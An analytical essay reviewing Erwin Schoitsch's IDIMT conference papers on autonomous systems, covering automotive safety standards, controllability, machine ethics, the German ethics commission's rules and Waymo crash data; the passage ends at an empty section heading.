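# Erwin Schoitsch's IDIMT papers on autonomous systems, ethics and society

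## The IDIMT conference and Schoitsch's papers there

Erwin Schoitsch is an Austrian engineer who has worked for more than fifty years at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna and its predecessors. He spent decades of that time on safety-critical computer systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Since at least 2010 he has also written for the Interdisciplinary Information Management Talks (IDIMT), a yearly conference in the Czech Republic. His recent papers there are overviews of how autonomous systems (machines or programs that make and carry out decisions without a human approving each one) affect safety, ethics and society. He returns to three disputed questions in them: whether engineers can show that such systems are safe, whether ethical rules can govern what the machines decide, and whether relying on digital technology makes a society more resilient or more fragile.

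Schoitsch retired in 2010 and has since worked for AIT as a freelancer, mostly in large European research projects. His role is to bring requirements from standards into the projects and project results into the standards. Since the 1980s he has worked on IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and he is helping with its third edition. He also sits on two working groups of the joint committee on artificial intelligence run by the standards bodies ISO and IEC.

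The *Erwin Schoitsch* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists his engineering publications from 1993 on, starting with a paper on redundant processes in distributed systems. He edited the proceedings of SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, when it met in Vienna in 1996 and 2010, and he co-edited its workshop volumes every year from 2016 to 2025. In 2014 he and three colleagues took failure mode and effects analysis, a safety method that lists how each part can fail and what follows, and applied it to security. A year later he and other colleagues tried two methods for analysing safety and security together on an automotive case. The IDIMT papers from 2018 on differ in that Schoitsch wrote them alone and they contain no experiments of his own.

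### The conference and his part in running it

IDIMT began in 1993, as Chroust, Doucek and Nedomová record in *25 Years of IDIMT*, a booklet for the 2017 anniversary. According to ERCIM News, the magazine of a European network of informatics institutes, two universities have organised it from the start: Prague's University of Economics and Business and, in Austria, the Johannes Kepler University Linz. Trauner, in Linz, publishes the peer-reviewed proceedings, and the citation databases Scopus and Web of Science index them.

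IDIMT is a small conference that covers a wide range of topics. Chroust, Doucek and Oskrdal (2022), in *IDIMT-2022, Digitalization of Society, Business and Management in a Pandemic*, counted 43 selected papers, ten keynote papers and two invited ones, from nine countries. The topics that year included supply chains, business reporting, cyber security and blackouts. Most attendees were presumably not safety engineers, which may be why Schoitsch's papers devote so many pages to introductions.

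The same volume lists ten topics, each with a person's name beside it, and Schoitsch's is beside "Smart Technologies for a Sustainable Green World". Since there are ten topics and ten keynotes, each topic probably had one keynote. A keynote at IDIMT seems to be the paper that opens a session, whereas at many conferences it is the main address to all attendees. Schoitsch's 2024 abstract describes that year's paper as a keynote and introduction to Session D.

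He has usually helped organise the session as well. Trauner Verlag lists his name with the topic "Autonomous Vehicles and Smart Environments" for 2023. In 2024 the ERCIM working group on dependable embedded systems, which he leads, co-organised Session D, on autonomous vehicles. The proceedings include six papers under that heading. His comes first, and others cover drone images for town councils and attack paths in industrial control systems. ERCIM News reported that in 2025 he co-organised the session "AI and Autonomous Systems" with Abdelkader Shaaban, a colleague at AIT. AIT's *Interdisciplinary Information Management Talks* entry lists him on the programme committee from September 2023 to October 2024, and its *IDIMT 2025 ICT in Business* entry lists both him and Shaaban for the following year. His IDIMT papers therefore often set the agenda for sessions he helped organise. AIT's database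 marks several of the papers as peer-reviewed, although reviewers of a survey have no measurements to check.

Gerhard Chroust, a longtime co-editor of the proceedings, is an emeritus professor at Linz who studies human factors and systemic questions in software development and disaster management. He was secretary general of the International Federation for Systems Research from 1993 to 2018. He was already editing the conference volumes with Petr Doucek of the Prague university in 1996 (Chroust and Doucek, *IDIMT-96*), and dblp's *Interdisciplinary Information Management Talks (IDIMT)* page lists him as co-editor for 2010, 2011 and 2012. He also co-edited the 2017 and 2022 volumes. Several of these volumes contain papers by Schoitsch, who was responsible for a topic in the 2022 volume. The two men's documented connection is therefore as editor and contributor. dblp lists no paper by the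 two together, and Chroust is not among the 2025 committee members.

### Four terms and a connected car

Readers of the papers need to know some engineering terms, which a connected car can illustrate. The car's automatic brake is a cyber-physical system, in which computers are connected to sensors and machinery so that software can act on the physical world. Radar measures the distance to the vehicle in front, and a program applies the brakes if the gap is too small. If the car also receives an ice warning from a roadside station, it is using the Internet of Things (IoT), the network through which everyday and industrial devices exchange data. Schoitsch (2018), in *Smart Systems Everywhere*, describes IoT as the infrastructure and cyber-physical systems as the basis of the "things" on it.

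A car, traffic lights, navigation services and cars from other makers together form a system of systems, in which separately built systems work together and can behave in ways that none of them shows alone. If a navigation service sends ten thousand drivers round the same traffic jam, the side streets can clog even though every car does what its maker intended. Heegaard and Schoitsch, in *Safety & Security Co-engineering*, their introduction to a 2015 theme in ERCIM News, stress that the parts can still be operated and managed independently while they serve a common goal. Their examples include the smart power grid and traffic management for automated driving.

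Dependability is the collective term for safety, security, reliability, availability and maintainability. A car's brake, for example, must not hurt anyone, and a stranger must not be able to take control of it by radio. It must also work every time, be ready when the driver sets off, and be repairable by a garage. These properties can conflict. A software update that closes a security hole also changes a program that engineers had already tested for safety. Schoitsch tends to extend the list. In 2018 he added resilience, robustness and sustainability, and from 2020 he used a broader term from ISO and IEC, trustworthiness.

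### The papers in order

Schoitsch published papers at IDIMT before the series of overviews began in 2017. dblp lists a 2010 paper on the challenges of systems of systems and a 2012 paper on lessons from disasters for assessing and certifying them. Neither title mentions ethics or society.

The emphasis had shifted by 2017, when Schoitsch's invited keynote *Smart Systems Everywhere* had the subtitle "How much Smartness is tolerable?". His 2018 paper kept the main title but had the subtitle "Intelligence, Autonomy, Technology and Society". It explains IoT and automated road traffic, then reviews ethical and legal initiatives of the time, from the engineering association IEEE to the European Parliament. Schoitsch ends by warning that drones and robots built for good civilian purposes can also be used for war or surveillance.

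*Beyond Smart Systems* (Schoitsch, 2019), again an invited keynote, adds two long sections. One presents Society 5.0, the Japanese government's 2016 plan for a "super-smart society" that uses digital technology to solve social problems. The other is a shortened version of the 20 rules for automated driving that a German ethics commission drew up in 2017. *Towards a Resilient Society* (Schoitsch, 2020), whose abstract also uses the word keynote, examines whether a society that depends on technology can be resilient at all, using Covid-19 and the climate crisis as test cases. *Trustworthy Smart Autonomous Systems-of-Systems* (Schoitsch, 2021) adds the United Nations' development goals, the European Green Deal and a chapter on machine ethics. AIT's entry for that paper lists Schoitsch as a speaker but does not call the talk a keynote.

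There is firm evidence of Schoitsch's topic for 2022, but not of a paper. If every topic had a keynote, he probably wrote one. *Autonomous Systems and Smart Environments for a Sustainable Life*, in the 2023 volume, is very probably his, because it matches the topic under his name and long passages of its abstract reappear in his 2024 abstract. The paper proposes a European version of Society 5.0, built on human rights and the Green Deal, and gives one worked example of smart technology reducing risks. His eight-page invited keynote, *Smart and Autonomous Systems Meeting Sustainability Challenges* (2024), continues the European theme and adds sovereignty in key technologies.

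In 2025 Schoitsch organised the session and served on the committee, but neither AIT nor dblp lists a paper of his from that year. The September 2026 conference addressed his subject under the title "Resilience: ICT, Business and Society". The University of Economics in Bratislava (2026), which says one of its faculties organised the conference, reported more than 50 participants and about 50 contributions in Hradec Králové. It named no speakers, so it is unclear whether Schoitsch took part.

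Zenodo, an open repository, has the full text of the four papers from 2018 to 2021, which are the best sources for following Schoitsch's reasoning. AIT's database has abstracts for 2023 and 2024, but an abstract is better evidence of what he set out to do than of how well he argued for it. The database also has a bibliographic entry for 2017, and dblp lists titles and page numbers for 2010 and 2012.

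### How Schoitsch builds a paper

The four full texts follow much the same plan. Schoitsch opens with the spread of smart systems, lists the European bodies and funding programmes that deal with them, reports on standards committees, sets out some ethical guidelines and closes with a warning or a question. His own judgments, often a sentence or two long, are usually the most interesting part, but they are easy to miss among the lists.

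Schoitsch's sources range from official documents to press stories and trade reports, and their quality varies a good deal. In 2018, for instance, he described a university whose own vending machines and smart light bulbs, some 5,000 devices, had slowed down its network, a case from the telecoms company Verizon. He also described a hotel in Styria whose owner paid 1,200 dollars after an attacker blocked the room locks, and he corrected the first news reports, which had said that guests were locked in when they were in fact locked out. The 2020 paper is less careful. It gives three examples of AI's effect on people's jobs and treatment, including Microsoft's replacement of journalists on its MSN news site, with only the note "taken from newsletters". The 2021 paper repeats all three. Its passage on European Green Cities, a non-profit organisation, uses the organisation's own "we" in places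 and leaves the Danish word for district heating untranslated in a list of services. Schoitsch cites the organisation's website, and much of the passage reads as if it was taken directly from there.

Schoitsch also takes part in the research and standards work he surveys. The 2018 paper presents AutoDrive, a European project on automated driving, as the first research project to include public acceptance in its work programme, and the acknowledgements list AutoDrive among the projects that funded the work. His committee seats let him learn about draft standards before outsiders do, and they also give him a reason to think standards important.

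Schoitsch reused passages from year to year. In 2018 he wrote a long passage on social media, which help people in emergencies and spread knowledge but also enable crimes, spread rumours, undermine belief in science and influence elections. He reprinted it almost word for word in 2019, mainly adding an aside about blockchain. That year he also reused a paragraph from 2018 on why nobody can yet predict the safety of systems that decide by machine learning, along with most of the conclusions. He repeated the 2019 account of European programmes in 2020 and 2021, by which time it was dated. In the 2021 paper he still calls Ursula von der Leyen the new President of the European Commission, an office she had held since December 2019. The 2020 and 2021 papers end with the same question in almost the same words.

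The chapter on machine ethics has the longest history. Most of it comes from an article that Schoitsch published in ERCIM News in July 2020. He even kept the article's remark that machine ethics is "referred to in the abstract", although the abstract of the 2021 paper does not mention it. The article had taken its discussion of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics from the 2018 IDIMT paper, so the same argument appeared in 2018, 2020 and 2021.

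Such repetition is not unusual in talks that open a session before a partly new audience, and Schoitsch does list earlier IDIMT papers in his references, though the 2021 list omits the ERCIM News article. But a claim is not better supported because he made it in several years. A repeated passage counts once, from the date it first appeared, and its only support is whatever source he had for it then. That support can be thin. Both versions of the social media passage, for example, say that "studies" have found young adults who use social media heavily to feel more isolated, but both cite the same single American study, by Brian Primack and colleagues.

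The changes between versions are a better guide to his thinking. When he reused the 2019 passage on Society 5.0 in 2020, he added the reservation that privacy and human independence are less of an issue in Japan than in Europe. In 2018 he listed three ways to decide what a machine should do when every option harms someone, and noted that each has drawbacks. In 2019 he kept the question but left out the three approaches.

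## Whether autonomous systems can be shown to be safe and trustworthy

Schoitsch makes his main argument about safety in a paragraph on machine learning that he wrote in 2018 and reprinted in 2019. He notes that autonomous systems make decisions based on data, using neural networks and other AI methods. Predicting the safety, security or resilience of such systems, he writes, is "not possible today or difficult to prove". He calls this a major obstacle to running them without human control. He concludes that existing standards and certification procedures "do not fit" and that engineers have to "re-think" both.

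Schoitsch does not say whether prediction is impossible or only difficult, and he cites no source for this step. The difference matters because if prediction is impossible, nobody can honestly certify such a system. If it is only difficult, engineers need more evidence, or a different kind, and may be able to keep much of their present method. Schoitsch does report a practical proposal from the semiconductor industry to train a network, validate it and then fix it in silicon, where it would work like a reflex. The network in the car would then be the one that engineers had tested, though they might still not have tested it enough.

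### Testing software that learns

Two years earlier, the American engineers Koopman and Wagner (2016) had given fuller reasons in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. In conventional development, a team writes down what each part must do and later tests the part against that specification. Koopman and Wagner pointed out that a learned system has no written specification. The training data serve as the requirements, and nobody knows whether they are complete. The resulting system can also be brittle. Their slides show two nearly identical pictures of a bus, only one of which a network recognises. Some route planners generate candidate paths at random, so they may behave differently when engineers repeat a test.

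Koopman and Wagner used New York's taxis to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel for their maker to prove them safe by driving alone. The city's 13,437 taxis cover about 941 million miles a year. In 2015 they had seven crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or one per 134 million miles. If crashes happen independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* million miles is e^(−*t*/134), which falls to 5 per cent at about 401 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without one such crash before its maker could be 95 per cent confident that it was at least as safe as the taxis. For 99 per cent confidence, the distance is 617 million miles. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, adds that, strictly, the maker may not change the system during such tests, so a software update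 would restart the count.

All this gives more reason to call the task "difficult" than "impossible". Koopman and Wagner proposed ways to extend established safety engineering, mainly by pairing the learned software with a monitor, a conventional program that engineers write to strict safety rules. The learned software drives, and the monitor shuts it down if the vehicle leaves a defined safe range. Only the monitor has to meet the safety requirements. Koopman and Wagner reported significant success with this approach, for example in stopping an unmanned vehicle that went too fast.

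Speed is easy to monitor, though. A monitor that checks whether the road ahead is clear has to recognise what is on the road, and if it uses a neural network for that, it has the original problem too. A moving car also needs a backup system to bring it to a safe stop after the shutdown. Koopman and Wagner think this is much easier than driving in general, because the backup system has to work for only a few seconds.

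### Controllability without a driver

Schoitsch's best example of a standard that does not fit autonomous systems is ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. It was first published in 2011, and a second edition followed in 2018. Engineers who apply it list what could go wrong in a car's electronics and rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability, which Schildbach summarises as the ability of an average driver to avoid the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

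The engineers add up the three values. A sum of 7 gives the lowest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), A, and a sum of 10 gives the highest, D. A sum below 7, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management. If a fault makes the steering pull towards oncoming traffic, the event could kill (S3) and the situation is very frequent (E4), so the rating depends on what the driver can do.

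| Controllability | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

The full grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* has the same three ratings. These ratings affect how reliable the hardware must be. According to Schildbach, random hardware faults may defeat a safety goal at most 100 times in a billion hours of operation at levels B and C, but only ten times at level D. The maker can therefore build the steering to a lower standard if the driver is capable.

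Schoitsch's 2018 claim that controllability is "no longer meaningful for automated vehicles" is too broad. SAE, an association of automotive engineers, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 a driver still supervises the car all the time and can correct it, so controllability is still meaningful. Schoitsch wrote in 2019 that practice had reached only levels 2 to 3. His claim applies to levels 4 and 5, where the car needs no driver, at least under set conditions. Such cars are now in service, but the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes American vehicles that need little or no human driving as generally confined to specific services in select cities.

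Engineers can still apply the method to fully autonomous cars by assuming the worst about controllability. Koopman and Wagner suggested in 2016 that full autonomy might mean zero controllability, since a passenger may be asleep when an emergency button is needed, and they wondered whether the scale needed a new class, C4. Schildbach expects the value generally to rise to C3, which gives the steering fault ASIL D. The method still works because severity and exposure distinguish hazards even when controllability is constant.

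### What the worst value leaves out

A C3 rating for the self-driving system does not cover the rest of the car. Engineers rated the brakes, tyres and lights on the assumption that a driver would cope when they failed. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, list things drivers do that no specification mentions. Drivers press harder on the pedal when the power assistance fails, hold the car straight after a tyre bursts, and steer by starlight when the headlights go out. A company that fits a self-driving kit to an ordinary car takes over these duties, but may not know what they are if the carmaker keeps its safety analysis private. Koopman and his co-authors recommend that the company obtain or reconstruct the carmaker's assumptions. Where that fails, they recommend that it analyse the vehicle's parts afresh and treat defects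 reported in comparable cars as faults that will occur.

Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 is based on the unstated assumption that a car is safe once a faulty function has stopped, because the driver can keep driving. A driverless car has to keep working despite the fault. He expected the standard's second edition to deal with this by treating availability as a property of the system.

The largest omission in ISO 26262 is harm without any fault. The standard covers malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. If a camera and its network work as designed and still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow, nothing has malfunctioned. A higher ASIL brings better hardware and a stricter development process, but it does not show whether the network has learned enough about pedestrians. ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering functions that depend on a correct picture of the surroundings,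 and the risk that they are inadequate even when nothing is broken. The driver problem remains, however, because *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

Some engineers would rather redefine controllability than always set it to its worst value. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) already describes it as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent the hazard. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) replaces the driver's reaction with two measures. Transferability is how reliably the car can hand over to a backup system that brings it to a safe state in time. Predictability is how well pedestrians and other drivers can tell what the car will do before they have to react. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3, and poor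 predictability raises the transferability class by one or two, up to a maximum of 3.

A car with a reliable backup (class 1) that other road users find hard to understand on some roads (class 2, a penalty of one) would score 2. If the score were used in the steering example, the sum would be 9 and the rating ASIL C. Shinde and colleagues, however, offer the score only as supporting evidence that leaves the official rating procedure unchanged, and they say its thresholds still need calibration against real data.

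The paper's most useful idea may be to compare the backup engineers designed with the one the vehicle can achieve in a given place. A truck may be built to pull over onto the hard shoulder, but if the shoulder is blocked, it can only stop in its lane. If tests show that the truck achieves a backup one class below the designed one, the maker has to qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads. The paper presents no trial of the method, and three of its six authors work at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary.

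### The standards since 2024

ISO has since published guidance on the systems Schoitsch had in mind. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) "tailors or extends" ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for parts of a car that use AI. It adds a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, and rules for managing training data. It also covers monitoring on the road and re-approving a network after retraining. According to the introduction, ISO 26262 is sufficient as it stands for some kinds of AI.

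In the same introduction, ISO says it is impossible to lay down detailed requirements that would bring the remaining risk to an acceptably low level, because AI has so many uses and changes so fast. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that its AI is safe enough. This supports Schoitsch in one respect, since a maker cannot certify a learned system by working through a fixed list of requirements. But the committee's method is recognisably the old one with additions, and Schoitsch's work on the third edition of IEC 61508 suggests that he, too, expects established standards to be extended.

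ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle, so it does not settle what to do about controllability. One such document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083. It gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of level 3 and level 4 systems, from design through testing to the period after launch, and also outlines cybersecurity. Neither document is a full international standard. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, seven months after publication, and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

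### The driver in the Vienna Convention

Schoitsch draws a parallel between the safety standard and traffic law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times, which he says "is no longer true". He cites a 2014 amendment to Articles 8 and 39. In the passage he quotes, vehicles whose equipment meets international technical rules count as conforming to Annex 5, the convention's technical conditions for vehicles.

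That passage is about equipment and does not mention the driver, so it cannot show that the treaty had dropped its requirement for one. In 2019 Schoitsch quoted the rule that every moving vehicle must have a driver, and he reported that test cars with higher levels of automation still needed a trained person on board as a fallback. On his evidence, the amendment allowed automated equipment in a car that still had a driver. His account ends in 2014, so it does not show what the treaty allows today.

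### Why connection makes security a safety matter

Safety engineers traditionally ask how often a part will fail by chance. An attacker can make many parts fail at once, at the worst moment, and can do so remotely if the system is networked. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 does not address this because security mattered little for older systems such as airbags.

Schoitsch's two best-known cases only partly illustrate the point. He writes that the owner of the Styrian hotel paid the attacker because the owner could not reprogram the room locks in time. Guests could still get out, since fire rules require room doors to open from the inside without a key. At the university, the hijacked vending machines and light bulbs kept sending requests about a seafood website, and could slow down the whole network because nobody had separated its parts. Schoitsch gives no source for the hotel case and reports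 no injuries in either case.

People lost a service. The hotel is a good example of safety engineering that worked, because the exit did not depend on the computer the attacker had blocked. A car at motorway speed has no such simple way out, and Schoitsch has to imagine an attack in which a blackmailer takes over the car during the journey and threatens to kill the people in it. His strongest real case is the December 2016 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, for which he cites the magazine *Wired*.

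He also mentions a British study, which he does not name, that warned a robber could stop an autonomous car just by stepping in front of it. This would require no fault or hacking, because the car would be working as its designers intended.

### Trust and trustworthiness

By 2020 Schoitsch had concluded that safety and security were too narrow a goal, and he turned to the ISO and IEC definitions of trust and trustworthiness. Trust is the degree to which a user or other stakeholder is confident that a system will behave as intended. Trustworthiness is "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Trust is thus an attitude in people, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. For example, a driver who dozes off in a level 2 car trusts it too much, because the car requires constant supervision.

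Schoitsch took the second definition from a July 2019 presentation by an ISO/IEC advisory group. It came with twelve example characteristics: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. Which of them apply depends on the product and its use, and those that apply need verification. In 2021 he repeated the twelve and added "but also societal and ethical properties". The addition appears to be his own, but a reader could easily take it for official wording because he no longer mentioned the advisory group.

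Engineers verify availability by agreeing on a figure, such as the share of hours in which a service must work, and measuring it. Some ethical demands can be verified the same way. Schoitsch gives the example of an employment service whose algorithm passed over older women. An auditor can compare how often the program rejects women of different ages with similar qualifications, but somebody first has to decide what difference counts as unfair, which cannot be settled by measurement.

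Broader demands, such as respect for human rights, are harder to verify. Schoitsch himself reports that discussion in the ISO/IEC groups on trustworthiness showed that even the definition of individual human rights differs among cultures and legal systems. Stakeholders in one country may also want incompatible things, as a car's passengers and the pedestrians in front of it sometimes do. An auditor can verify that a system meets a written rule that is precise enough to test. "Societal and ethical properties" in general are not that precise, and Schoitsch does not say whose expectations should count or how to test whether a system meets them.

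## Whether ethical rules can govern machine decisions

In 2021 Schoitsch sorted autonomous systems into three groups by the ethical problems they raise. The first is machines, such as cars in traffic and robots that work beside people, that may face situations where every possible action harms someone. The second is programs that support decisions in government offices, courts and hiring, and may treat people unfairly. The third is systems that people can misuse to spread information nobody can prove true or false, which may influence elections or trials.

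The groups need different remedies. A car has a fraction of a second to act, so any rule has to be in its software beforehand. A rejected job applicant can appeal, and an official can overrule the program. A rule on faked recordings has to bind the person who makes the recording or the company that sells the tool. Schoitsch writes mostly about the first group, although the other two probably affect more people.

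### Asimov's laws

Schoitsch begins with the laws of robotics that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Asimov later put a "zeroth" law above all three, which forbids robots to harm humanity or let it come to harm.

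The ranking settles conflicts between laws. If someone orders a robot to hurt a bystander, the robot refuses, because the first law outranks the second. But the ranking doesn't help when the first law conflicts with itself. Schoitsch's example is a robotic surgeon, which must cut a patient to heal him and so has to judge which risk of harm is acceptable. He compares the zeroth law to the old question of whether one may kill a dictator who endangers millions. He also cites *The Robots of Dawn*, a novel about a robot whose mind apparently collapsed under such a conflict. Schoitsch attributes that idea to "other authors", but Asimov wrote this novel too.

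The laws also depend on who counts as a human being. Schoitsch points out that people have at times regarded whole groups as less than human, as in genocide, and he asks what would happen to the laws in a robot built for an army. He concludes that we have to look at the humans behind the machines. This is his better objection, because it applies even if the rules never conflict.

In 2018 Schoitsch wrote that the question of whether practical laws can guarantee safe and peaceful coexistence with robots "has no positive answer" valid in all foreseeable situations. By 2020, in ERCIM News, he had softened this to say that the question has no definitive answer. Both versions set a very high standard, because no human legal code guarantees peaceful coexistence in every situation, and societies still use them. Asimov's plots depend on his laws of robotics failing, so they show that those laws conflict,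 but not that all rules must.

### One person or two

Suppose a driverless car comes round a bend and cannot stop in time. It can either hit two pedestrians in its lane or swerve and hit a third at the roadside. Asimov's first law forbids both. In 2018, Schoitsch listed three ideas for such cases but did not name their drawbacks.

The first idea is to copy average human behaviour, to which Schoitsch adds "whatever this means". If 60 drivers in 100 would brake in a straight line and 40 would swerve, the average of their paths is one that none of them would take. The car could do what most drivers would do, but it would then be copying a reflex, since drivers have no time to think at such a moment.

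There is also a legal difficulty, which the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) explains. The German transport minister appointed this panel, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives. In its view, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, because a court can consider the special circumstances afterwards. A programmer makes the decision in advance, perhaps years earlier, so can hardly plead an emergency.

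The second idea is to rank whom to protect. Schoitsch's examples are the people in the car and vulnerable road users such as cyclists and pedestrians. All three people in this case are pedestrians, so neither ranking settles it, and a finer one would have to use numbers, age or health. Where a ranking does apply, it favours the same group every time. Putting passengers first makes pedestrians bear the risk of a car they did not choose to ride in, while putting pedestrians first means the car may kill its own passenger. The commission imagines a car on a hillside road that can avoid a group of children only by driving over the cliff. A human driver may choose to give up his life, but the commission is troubled by a programmer making that choice for him.

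The third idea, making the programmer liable, settles who is responsible for the crash and might make designers more careful, but it doesn't tell them whom the car should hit. It also fits machine-learned software poorly, because no programmer wrote a specific line of code that determined the choice. Elsewhere in the same paper, Schoitsch expects liability to pass to the manufacturer, so that the driver's licence becomes a vehicle licence.

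The commission also wants responsibility to move to manufacturers and operators under ordinary product liability. It compares automated driving systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable precaution. By the same standard, bereaved families might have no claim against the company whose software made the decision.

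### The German rules

The commission's ninth rule bans any distinction between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and forbids "offsetting" victims against one another. Yet it adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", even though a car that always hits one person instead of two seems to be offsetting victims.

The commission's solution relies on the fact that, when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. Someone equally likely to be any of the three pedestrians has a two-in-three chance of being hit if the car goes straight on, and one-in-three if it swerves. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree in advance that the car should swerve. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

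However, it adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally. A policy of hitting the smaller group does not quite meet this condition, because people who usually walk alone benefit less from it than people who walk in groups.

The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. The pedestrian at the roadside is in no danger until the car swerves, so the commission's position probably means that the car should brake and stay in its lane, even though it will hit two people. If the car is already skidding and will hit one side or the other, all three are in danger. The commission thinks it reasonable then to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but its members did not fully agree and asked for more study. The answer therefore depends on whether the roadside pedestrian was already in danger, which the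 software would have to work out in an instant.

The commission admits as much in its eighth rule, which states that nobody can program a choice between one life and another so that it is "ethically unquestionable". This supports Schoitsch's doubts about universal laws. But a rule can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Under the seventh rule, cars must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The commission knew of exceptions, such as a collision with a road tanker that causes an oil spill, but kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it has the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.

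In 2019 Schoitsch reproduced both parts of the commission's ninth rule, the ban on offsetting victims and the permission to reduce injuries. In 2020 he cut the 20 rules to six points and kept only the ban from the ninth, which makes the commission look stricter than it was.

### Whether dilemmas should guide design

One can also object that such dilemmas are too rare to guide design. A car that can detect three pedestrians early enough to compare them can usually brake for them, so lower speeds and better sensors would save more people than any rule about victims. The commission leans toward this view in its fifth rule, under which designers must prevent critical situations from arising. Its suggestions include defensive driving, better brakes and limiting the cars to traffic they can handle. In 2017 it also noted that no car yet had the information that textbook dilemmas assume, such as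 a reliable forecast of the harm from each course of action.

The objection is right about where engineers should put most of their effort, but ordinary driving raises the ethical question too. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic. The risk each time is tiny, but a fleet makes the same choice millions of times. Its designers are therefore dividing risk between cyclists and passengers, even if none of the cars ever faces a dilemma.

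### A positive balance of risks

The commission's second rule, which Schoitsch quoted in 2018, allows automated systems to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving ("a positive balance of risks"). Crash records can be used to test this requirement. Much of the best evidence comes from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in American cities.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.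 According to Loupia, the gap is even wider for pedestrians and cyclists, so the cars do not seem to protect passengers by endangering people outside.

Waymo can count its own miles and crashes, but the human crash rate is an estimate that depends on which drivers, roads and crashes the company chooses for comparison. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In Koopman and Wagner's figures, New York's taxis had one crash that killed or seriously injured someone per 134 million miles, or about two in the distance Waymo covered. A fleet could have 95 per cent fewer crashes than that only by having none. If the 95 per cent figure covers the same miles, Waymo must be counting a much wider class of crashes as serious, or comparing its cars with drivers who crash far more often than those taxis. Either choice may be reasonable,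 but the percentage means little to readers who do not know which one Waymo made.

A company's own comparison can therefore show only that its cars do better on the measure it chose, and any broader claim needs an independent check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made one in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

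Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical of the study, because crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Even so, an outside body, like Waymo itself, found a lower crash rate. The size of the benefit in a new city remains uncertain.

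In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

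These incidents would not appear in a count of crashes. Freeway roadworks must also make up a small part of the 270 million miles, so they have little effect on the average. On present evidence, Waymo passes the commission's test for injuries on the city streets it serves, but it has not shown that it passes on freeways. The commission's third rule calls for official monitoring as well as licensing, and in California the regulator acted on a danger that did not show up in the crash figures.

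### Guidelines and law

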